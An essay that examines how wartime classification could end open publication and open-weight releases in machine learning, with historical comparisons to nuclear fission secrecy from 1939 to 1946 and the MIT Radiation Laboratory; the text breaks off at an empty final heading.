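# Wartime Classification of AI Research and the End of Open Publication and Open Weights

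## How machine learning results spread and how states can stop them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Almost all of today's leading AI systems use it. For most of its history the field has relied on open publication. Researchers, including many at companies, publicly released their methods and results as papers, talks or code, and governments mostly did not interfere. But governments have restricted other sciences in wartime, most famously nuclear physics in the 1940s, and in 2026 both the United States and China moved to control some AI models or know-how in peacetime.

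Would a major war, especially one between those two countries, end open publication in machine learning? Answering this means predicting which measures governments would adopt against papers, code, models and conferences, and how each measure would affect the speed of AI progress. Secrecy slows diffusion, the spread of a method from those who found it to others who can use it, but a war might also bring a concentrated, state-backed effort that moves faster than the open field did. A government could impose sweeping secrecy without much slowing its best laboratory. No such war is under way, so any answer is an inference from older cases and the disputes of 2026.

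### How one method gets out

In a hypothetical case, a team in a company's laboratory finds a way to train a language model to the same standard with half the computing power.

If the team publishes, it usually starts with a preprint, a paper posted online before any referee has checked it. Everyone can read it within a few days, and it contains the idea, the headline results and often enough detail for a specialist to try to reproduce the work. In machine learning, referees judge new work at conferences more than in journals, and the process is slow. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, takes submissions in the spring and meets in December, by which time specialists have often read the preprint. A conference adds selection by referees and several days in which people who build models talk to each other. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible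 AI Research*, counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

Code is usually released with the paper or some time after it, and it includes details the text leaves out, such as the exact settings and the small tricks that keep a training run stable. Coakley and colleagues cite a replication study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that came with both code and data, but only five of fifteen that came with data alone. The samples are tiny, but the difference is in the expected direction. The share of empirical papers offering open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. That figure is somewhat generous because the language model used for the count checked only whether a paper mentioned a link, not whether the code worked.

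The company might also release the model itself. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and training code are public. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves "open-source" for models released with their weights, data and training code. It lists open-weight startups including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Reflection and Poolside in the United States. Weights can be sent across the world in hours, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users who can adapt an open-weight model still cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data. In the invented case, rivals would get a good, cheap model but might still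 not know how the team made it cheap.

The method can get out even if the company publishes nothing. Employees who change jobs take knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which obvious approaches failed and how much each failure cost, and it can spread as fast as a new employer can hire them. Customers can also copy a model's behavior through distillation, in which they send it a great many questions and train their own model on the answers. Distillation doesn't reveal the method, but it can begin the day the model goes on sale. A company can forbid it in its terms of service and watch for suspicious bulk use, but it still has to show customers the answers they pay for.

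Sometimes a rival can replicate a result knowing little more than that it is possible. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek replicated the advance within a few months with its own model, R1.

That example is a weaker guide to wartime than it looks, because DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which used many innovations from outside the company. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 17 innovations in V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. The outside share may well be higher than twelve in seventeen, since developers tend to cite their own work. R1 shows how quickly a strong laboratory can fill one gap when it can read the rest of the field's research, but not what the same laboratory could do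 after the field had stopped publishing for years.

### The tools a state has

Governments have at least eight ways to interfere with all this. The tools differ mainly in whom they bind.

| Tool | How it works | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The government decides that only cleared people with a need to know may see certain information | Papers, talks and code from people inside the secret project | Rediscovery by outsiders, or use of what is already public |
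| Export control | A sender needs a license to pass goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals | Chip sales, transfers of closed weights, technical help to a foreign firm | Spread among citizens at home; US rules also mostly exempt published material |
| Secrecy order | The government forbids an inventor to disclose what a patent application contains | Disclosure of an invention that somebody has tried to patent | Anything whose inventor never files |
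| Prepublication review | Authors show a paper to an authority, which can ask for or order changes | Particular details, before they are out | Papers nobody submits, and ideas whose importance the reviewers miss |
| Sanctions | The government bars dealings with listed people, firms or institutions | Joint projects and services for those on the list | Their reading of public papers |
| Visa rules | The government decides who may enter, study and work | Foreign students, hires and conference visitors | Remote work, and knowledge that people take home |
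| Control through funding | A grant or contract sets terms on what the recipient may release | Publication by laboratories that need the money | Work that a company pays for itself |
| Informal request | An official asks researchers to hold something back | Release by anyone who agrees, within days and without a new law | Release by anyone who refuses, or whom nobody thought to ask |

Classification is the strongest of these measures inside a government project, but its reach into private work is limited. In the United States it ordinarily covers only information that the government owns or controls, and courts seldom allow a prior restraint, a legal bar on speech before publication. The main exception is Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that is secret from the moment it is created, whoever creates it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* takes this "born secret"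 rule as proof that a state can regulate information in some circumstances, but doubts that such a regime would hold up over time. Officials would struggle to know which ideas to control, and a duty to register every promising one would burden research for an uncertain return.

That objection applies most strongly to a peacetime regulator trying to police an entire field. A government at war could concentrate on the few organizations with enough chips to train the largest models and accept leaks from the rest of the field. It would then not need to recognize every important idea in advance.

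None of the eight tools can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues stress that anyone can copy and pass on released weights indefinitely, and that license terms do little to restrain users. Chinese users, for example, allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes that the license explicitly prohibited. A release freeze, meaning a halt to new open-weight releases, would therefore leave existing models in use everywhere, including in the enemy's country. A state could ban hosting or possession on its own territory, which would probably deter companies and universities but would not affect copies abroad. A freeze can affect only future models, and how much that matters depends on the frontier lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in the best open-weight one. That lag has lately been a matter of months.

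Visa rules work by keeping people out, which harms a country that depends on foreign researchers. The United States was already attracting far fewer of them before any war. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone.

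### What the leading companies already withhold

Frontier AI companies already withhold much of their research for commercial reasons, so a wartime government would be restricting a field that is only partly open.

According to the same Stanford HAI chapter, industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and the developers of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four were fully open source, according to a Fudan University summary of the index.

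Another Stanford project scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project changed its criteria between those years, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but some of the findings don't depend on the scoring. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 models, and IBM was the only one of the thirteen companies to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. Developers that release weights can also be quite opaque, including three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba.

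Coakley and colleagues found that, since 2018, conference papers with at least one industry author have documented their methods more fully than purely academic ones. But the share of papers with an industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly the work that no longer gives them an edge, which would explain both facts. If so, good documentation in published papers is not evidence about the work companies don't publish. In June 2026, the journalist Laura Bratton reported in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* that the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski was urging academics to publish more openly, in reaction to frontier companies publishing less.

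The long rise in code sharing may also have ended. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying research, examined accepted papers at five machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. It found a marked fall in code sharing at all five in 2025, and a milder fall in the sharing of weights. At two of them, CVPR and ICLR, the decline goes back to 2023. This is more consistent with Coakley and colleagues' findings than the headline figures suggest, because their trend line for code sharing at ICLR rises by almost five percentage points a year until 2021 and is flat from 2022.

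The clearest look at what a frontier company holds back comes from METR, an outside research organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR access for part of 2026 to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their content. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

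A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the basis for the redactions. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, answered on December 4, 2026 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted material. White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also has public and private versions, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private one. In effect, the company already runs a need-to-know system in which its own staff have the most access, a trusted evaluator has less, and Parliament has no more than the public.

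So an order to classify training methods would change less for a company like this than for a university or an open-weight developer. A university department depends on publishing, teaches foreign students and examines theses in public, while an open-weight developer's product is the model weights it releases. Both would have to stop their main work under such an order.

Classification would still change some things for the frontier companies. Commercial secrecy rests on contracts and is leaky, because an engineer can resign and join a competitor a week later. Classification would add clearances and criminal penalties, probably exclude many foreign employees, and make outside reviews like METR's depend on the government's permission. It might also improve protection against spies, since a company that doesn't publish a method can still fail to guard it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*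 (2025) argues that security for algorithmic secrets is likely more neglected than security for weights.

### How much progress depends on sharing

If the leading companies have stopped sharing most of their methods and AI is still advancing quickly, publication may no longer matter much to the pace of progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to larger amounts of computing power, with only modest contributions from shared or developer-specific techniques. It estimates that shared algorithmic improvements made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period it studied, and that developer-specific technology produced differences of up to 61-fold in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a change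 over time and the second is the widest gap between developers.

Taken at face value, these measurements imply that closing the journals and conferences would set back a well-supplied laboratory fairly little, at least at first, and would most hurt those that cannot buy more chips to compensate. But the measurements come from a period when anyone could read thousands of new papers a year. Private techniques grow partly out of public ones, and nobody has observed what happens to private techniques when open publication stops.

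*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with less computing power catch up with the frontier. Its basic model assumes that improvements in hardware and algorithms reach everyone, but the paper acknowledges that leading companies may keep their innovations to themselves, which could slow catching up substantially. Developers who are behind would still catch up in the long run, provided that progress shared across the field does not fall to zero. Commercial secrecy has not brought it anywhere near zero. A war in which both sides classified their research might bring it closer, although publication in third countries, the states that are not main belligerents, would probably preserve some shared progress.

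## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946

Physicists went from publishing openly on nuclear fission to publishing almost nothing in about eighteen months, and they started the change before any government asked for it. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Each split releases a great deal of energy, and if it also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows. Within weeks, physicists in several countries saw that a chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb.

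### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

The campaign for secrecy began with Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Spencer Weart reconstructed the campaign from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In Britain, Szilard had patented his ideas and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. By January 1939 he was in New York, urging Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction unlikely.

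On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was the only one besides Columbia's running the crucial test of whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard warned of bombs and promised to cable if the physicists in New York agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but didn't bring up secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

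Fermi and Szilard had by then found the same thing, and the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. Szilard's circle then cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Authors would keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but editors would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted it could work. Joliot's final answer, in early April, was "my opinion is to publish now."

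Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. The pact seemed to come from two refugees with little standing, so he did not expect everyone to keep to it. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which the French considered a much nearer prospect than a bomb. The French also doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. An American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already seen the same neutrons, which made the Americans appear to be leaking. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, mentions only a similar mix-up, over one letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart's longer list is more believable, since most of his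 reasons would have applied without any mix-up.

The Columbia physicists released their papers, and on April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, above the true figure of about 2.5. Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. George Thomson in Britain decided to warn his government, and two separate groups in Germany wrote to theirs. Weart blames the French paper for setting off official research programs in both countries and calls the failure of Szilard's effort disastrous.

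That may be too hard on Joliot. Fission was a German discovery, already in print, and German physicists would probably have done the neutron experiment before long. But one good laboratory in a friendly country was enough to break a voluntary pact, and a laboratory in a third country might do the same today.

### The Breit committee

After war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals continued to publish fission research. Szilard asked the government's small Advisory Committee on Uranium to organize secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. The government would do nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

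Szilard had already held back a paper of his own with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor. In late May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back another, which predicted that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new fissionable element. That element was plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but had not connected their work with fission. British scientists were furious, and Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his history of US classification, records an official protest through the British embassy. A system that relies on authors' own judgment will leak, because authors who do not see why a result matters will not think to withhold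 it.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, helped set up the Reference Committee through the National Research Council and chaired its panel on uranium. Editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to the panel by mail and told the editors whether to print them. No law required this review. Breit promised authors eventual publication under the original date, much as Szilard had proposed a year earlier. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed any such procedure six months before, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis." German troops were then pursuing the remnants of the French army. The war had also removed one of Joliot's objections, because the French and British had stopped publishing and an American who held back a paper no longer risked Paris publishing first.

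The arrangement held. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* after discovering plutonium in December 1940, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a review in *Inference*. Smyth adds that the committee soon had almost nothing to review, because most American physicists had gone into war work.

### Fermi's graphite and the German choice of heavy water

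The best-known result that physicists withheld in 1940 concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and that absorbs very few neutrons. The realistic candidates were heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce, and graphite, which was common but useless if impure. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that the absorption was encouragingly low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side and Fermi complied.

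In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg also measured how likely a carbon nucleus is to capture a neutron. He got 7.5 millibarns, where Fermi and Anderson had got 3.0, and concluded that graphite would not work. German physicists turned to heavy water from Norway, but they never had enough. *Piles of piles* (2020) describes how Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted the supply. Weart and Quist both conclude that publishing the Columbia figure of 3.0 might have changed the course of the German program.

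*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes nearly every part of this. Park and colleagues reread the German reports, redid the calculations with modern data, and found that both sides had used the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which threw off their absorption figures by about a fifth. Fermi's 3.0 is close to the modern value of 3.15, but they attribute that to luck, since his experiment had errors of its own and a repetition in 1942 gave 4.9. Impure graphite was a bigger problem for Bothe. The best German graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons, and was less pure than any graphite in Fermi's experiments. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron within months. The German army also acknowledged it in a February 1942 review, but judged purer carbon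 practically impossible to make. Siemens had made its graphite from American petroleum coke until the imports stopped in January 1940.

The physicist Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), also thought that Bothe's measurements were correct but his graphite was contaminated. Unlike Park and colleagues, he still counted the rejection of graphite as one of the German scientists' failures.

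Publishing the Columbia figure would have confirmed a number the Germans already had, since Werner Heisenberg, their program's leading theorist, had predicted 3.0 millibarns in 1939. A measurement carries more weight than a prediction, so it might have led them to look for boron sooner, but it would not have supplied the coke. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) argues that the German government dropped the bomb effort in 1942 because it required an enormous industrial investment and could not produce results during the war. This evidence suggests that keeping the graphite result secret gave the Allies a small advantage at most. Secrecy might have mattered much more if the Germans had lacked an idea rather than a material.

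### Secrecy without money, and then with it

The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, but a purchase secured their supply. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that was making graphite from an unusually pure local coke. The company was too small to supply a full-scale reactor, so they went to National Carbon, the largest producer, and offered the highest priority rating in the war economy. A liaison official quoted by Park and colleagues complained that nobody had previously applied more than a C rating to graphite, and that the offer had "stopped the entire graphite business." Within a week the War Production Board had commandeered National Carbon's capacity. On December 2, 1942, the day the last shipment reached Chicago, Fermi's reactor achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

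American fission research was secret for a year and a half before it got much money, so the effects of secrecy and money can be roughly separated. The early sums below come from Smyth. The later ones come from the project's official history, which the historian Stan Norris reproduced in a comment on Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

| Date | Secrecy | Money |
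|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | A few authors hold back papers | $6,000 from the Army and Navy for materials |
| November 1940 | Breit's panel reviews papers, and government-funded scientists work in compartments | A first research contract of $40,000 |
| November 1941 | The same | Sixteen projects, about $300,000 in all |
| 1943 | Army security across the whole project | $345 million in the year |
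| August 1944 | The same | $111 million in one month, the peak |

The work went slowly while it was secret but still small. By November 1941 the radar laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million dollars, many times the combined budget of all the uranium projects. British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, American reviewers came to agree, and in December 1941 officials decided to expand the work. The Army took over in June 1942 and ran the effort as the Manhattan Project, with General Leslie Groves in charge from that September. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, finds that employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. Turnover was high, and he estimates that about 485,000 people in total worked on the bomb before the war ended. The first test took place on July 16, 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

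The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). About 80% went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%. Wellerstein argues that people should think of the bomb as a feat of industrial production more than of research, and that Germany was never close to building one because it never reached the industrial stage.

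Secrecy did speed the project up somewhat. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, calls it "a blessing in disguise", because officials could make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. Groves knew the money would come as long as the White House backed him. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, recalled telling the Air Force secretary in 1950 that a command like Groves's needed enough secrecy to keep others from interfering, and that only a war made this possible. These advantages were real but administrative. Secrecy let Groves gamble on several costly production methods at once without a public argument, though it also required remote sites and some subterfuge in finding labor and supplies. A secret AI project would presumably also get most of its speed from resources, in its case chips and electricity, and less from escaping scrutiny.

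### What compartmentalization cost

Compartmentalization is the practice of giving each worker on a secret project only the information that worker's task requires. Quist traces it to the engineer Vannevar Bush and the other civilian scientific administrators who ran the National Defense Research Committee from June 1940. The committee adopted it to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. Groves inherited the rule and enforced it strictly, and scientists later blamed him for it.

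Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start the secrecy, became its best-known critic. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had kept Americans from realizing in the fall of 1940 that they could separate enough "light uranium", the rare isotope U-235, to make bombs. British scientists, who worked without such barriers, reached this conclusion and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard claimed that without the delay, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. He was therefore estimating a loss of more than a year, since the Normandy landings took place fourteen months before Hiroshima.

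The arithmetic is plausible, since about that much time passed between the fall of 1940 and the decision to expand. But it assumes that officials would have acted on the insight at once, and the same officials had spent only $6,000 in the first half of 1940. Some of the blame also belongs to individuals. Quist thinks that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, probably delayed the American effort considerably by failing to pass on an early draft of the British report, and that Breit probably did the same by being secretive about his own part of the research.

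A better-documented case is thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium that the Navy was developing separately. Groves knew of the Navy's pilot plant in December 1942, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt the method until 1944. According to Szilard, it did so only because at least two scientists broke the rules and told colleagues of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, about the Navy's work. An Army representative later told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Quist also repeats a story that a visiting Los Alamos scientist averted a nuclear accident at an enrichment plant where compartmentalization had kept the staff from learning of the risk. However, later measurements indicated that the original equipment would have been safe.

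Groves defended compartmentalization as a way of keeping people at work. He testified in 1954 that if he had brought the project's scientific leaders into the whole of it, "they would never do their own job", because there was too much of scientific interest to distract them. This argument is reasonable for someone running an enrichment plant to a fixed design, but much weaker for researchers who do not yet know which facts they will need. The secretary of Bush's committee, who did not object to secrecy itself, wrote afterwards that his organization had probably carried compartmentalization too far, though he thought it had helped to win the armed services' trust.

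Under a compromise Oppenheimer found at Los Alamos, scientists could talk fairly openly with one another but were isolated from nearly everyone else. He held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about problems from across the laboratory, and Groves reluctantly tolerated it. Guards, censored mail and limits on travel restricted the staff's contact with the outside.

Germany's uranium work was compartmentalized too. The army office in charge of it distributed reports on a need-to-know basis, and Park and colleagues note that Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in the graphite he had tested.

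### What Moscow learned

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to a biographical note from Scientific Russia, he took this as a sign of secret weapons work in the West and wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research. The Nuclear Museum reports that he had also sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov several pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. Earlier, Flerov and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and no American had responded. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, recalled that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb, according to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books.

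Flerov's letter to Stalin about the missing papers probably gets too much credit for the Kremlin's new interest in fission. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* attributes that interest to intelligence reports on the British and American programs, which arrived soon after the German invasion of June 1941, before Flerov wrote. Even in Scientific Russia's version, the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. A specialist could tell from the missing papers that something was going on, but the government seems to have needed intelligence from spies before it acted.

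People inside the United States drew similar conclusions from their colleagues' absence. Oppenheimer told senators in 1945 that probably every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing, because so many physicists had gone to one remote place. A public minerals yearbook for 1943 also stated that physics laboratories had used most of that year's uranium for research on isotopes as a source of energy. A sudden silence is informative mainly when researchers had been publishing openly, so AI companies that stopped describing their training methods years ago would reveal less by going quiet than university groups would.

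The Soviets learned far more from spies than they could have inferred. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely followed that design. The secrecy therefore hid the bomb from the American public and most of the government, but not from the Soviet Union, which would become the main rival. Historians still argue over how many years the spies saved the Soviets, who had to build the industry themselves. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb. Stolen model weights would be more useful than a stolen bomb design, because a thief with enough chips can run the model immediately.

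### The Smyth Report and Restricted Data

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published Smyth's account, known as the Smyth Report. It explained the physics of the bomb and the history of the project, including Szilard's failed pact and Breit's committee. Wellerstein explains that physics dominated the report because it needed the least protection, since physicists around the world already knew the basic ideas. The report left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how that had absorbed most of the effort. Officials also began to loosen some wartime restrictions. In April 1946 the *Physical Review* received an Army statement in favor of releasing useful scientific information withheld during the war (APS News, 2024).

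Congress's first atomic energy bill, drafted by War Department lawyers, failed after scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge campaigned against its security rules and the power it gave the military. Senator Brien McMahon's bill, introduced in December 1945, was meant to leave basic science free and restrict only the related technical information. One witness told senators that in his experience the two run into each other "in indescribable confusion." Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States. The final Atomic Energy Act, which became law on August 1, 1946, applied its restrictions to both basic science and technical information.

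The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created Restricted Data, the "born secret" category now cited in arguments about regulating AI. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Such information is secret without an official having to classify it, so the government decides only whether to release it. Quist points out that in principle a private citizen could make a discovery and then lack the clearance to possess it.

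The government has used this power over private work sparingly, mostly by asking for compliance. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked for cuts to physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and *Scientific American* removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they did. The government has gone to court only once against a private party that refused, in the 1979 case over *The Progressive* magazine. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) calls the policy constitutionally questionable and dates its most recent use to 2001, when the Secretary of Energy classified a private laser process for separating isotopes. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021), describes the wider system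 as powerful but "messy, inconsistent, and often self-defeating."

The rule was also easier to apply in 1946 than it would be in a field like machine learning, because for years almost all American nuclear information came from government facilities and the government owned nearly all the fissionable material. Once Congress wanted private companies to build power reactors, it had to give them access to nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the Restricted Data category but made declassification easier. The commission could now release anything that posed no "undue risk," whereas the old law had let it release only what would not harm national defense.

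## The MIT Radiation Laboratory and its postwar publications

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed microwave radar in secret from 1940 to 1945. Radar can find a ship or an aircraft in darkness or cloud by sending out short pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. The organizers chose the laboratory's name to suggest nuclear physics and so conceal the radar work. Within this secrecy, the staff talked fairly freely with one another and with allied laboratories, and after the war they published much of what they had learned in 28 volumes. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, tried to limit what its workers shared with one another and released little of its engineering after the war.

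### The magnetron and the money

Britain, Germany and the United States all developed radar during the 1930s, and each kept it secret without knowing how far the others had got. When British and American officials compared notes in September 1940, they found that Britain and the US Navy had each paid to develop nearly the same system, with the same frequency and main features. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War*, a study of radar and atomic weapons, attributes the American lag before the war partly to compartmentalized research with no central direction. Germany had too many competing agencies that did not communicate well.

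Engineers in all three countries wanted shorter wavelengths, because a wave a few centimeters long can form a narrow beam from an antenna small enough for a fighter plane. Nobody could generate enough power at those wavelengths; the best American tube produced about one watt at ten centimeters. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists in Birmingham, built the cavity magnetron, which produced kilowatts. That September a British mission led by the scientific adviser Henry Tizard brought one to Washington, with authority to trade any British secret for American ones. The United States was still neutral, and its Army and Navy agreed to the exchange expecting to learn little about radar. Bell Telephone Laboratories then tested the magnetron and measured about 15 kilowatts.

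The National Defense Research Committee gave MIT a first contract of $455,000 in October 1940. The laboratory nearly disbanded the following year because its physicists were on one-year leave and their universities wanted to know by spring whether they would return, but Congress did not approve the next year's funding until the end of June. Karl Compton, MIT's president, recalled in Henney's *Index* (1953), the last volume of the laboratory's series, that MIT guaranteed half a million dollars in salaries and John D. Rockefeller Jr. guaranteed another half million. In mid-1941 the committee became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid universities and companies to do war research in their own buildings.

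About 15 physicists attended the first meeting in November 1940. Most of them had never heard of microwaves, but by January 4 they had a radar set on a roof that picked up echoes from the Boston skyline, and in March they flew one. By August 1945 the laboratory employed 3,897 people, including 1,189 scientists and engineers. By then, industry had produced more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment that originated there. The laboratory's own spending peaked at close to $4 million a month, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later defense laboratory. That was less than a twentieth of what the Manhattan Project spent in its most expensive month.

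### Secrecy around the laboratory, exchange within it

Outsiders learned almost nothing. At Army maneuvers in the fall of 1940, Compton found that even generals could not approach the radar sets unless they were directly involved in operating them. Recruits signed secrecy agreements before anyone told them what the laboratory was for. *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute* (1946), by the laboratory's director, Lee DuBridge, describes five years of work under "tight military security."

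The parent committee's rule on compartmentalization, which Groves inherited for the bomb, formally covered radar too, but the laboratory applied it loosely. Division heads met every week to set priorities, and the groups that developed components kept in close touch with those that built whole radar sets. DuBridge wrote in Henney that this contact "multiplied the effectiveness of the whole Laboratory manyfold." As director, he had reason to praise the laboratory, but he also gave a concrete example. In June 1941 an American set went to England for trials against a British one. The British set had the better receiver and the American set had the more powerful transmitter, so engineers combined the two parts into a set that outperformed both originals.

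Competing companies shared their work as well. Bell, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry had people on the committee that oversaw the laboratory, and many manufacturers kept engineers there. The companies expected large military orders, and the government took title to inventions made under the laboratory's contract, so they had less to gain from withholding their work. A wartime government that put the frontier AI companies behind one security barrier might likewise increase sharing among them while ending their sharing with everyone else, though the companies would probably want similar compensation.

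Radar was also easier to discuss than the bomb. The enemy already had it, and thousands of ordinary soldiers and sailors had to operate it, so designers needed constant reports from the field. By early 1945, about fifty officers were visiting the laboratory on an average day. Military AI would presumably require similar contact between designers and users, so extreme compartmentalization would hamper its development.

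The pressure to deliver equipment crowded out research. DuBridge called research in the true sense a small though vital part of the work, and said protecting long-range problems was always a struggle. For work on one-centimeter waves, the organizers used a separate laboratory at Columbia University, away from the demand for finished sets. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who headed research, estimated that five years of war had brought about twenty years of normal progress in fields such as antennas and microwave circuits, while basic science had stalled. That is one insider's impression, and the fourfold speedup probably owes a great deal to how little anyone had done with microwaves before 1940. But his account fits the laboratory's staffing, which drew on people from 69 academic institutions, most of whom had put other research aside.

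### How the results came out

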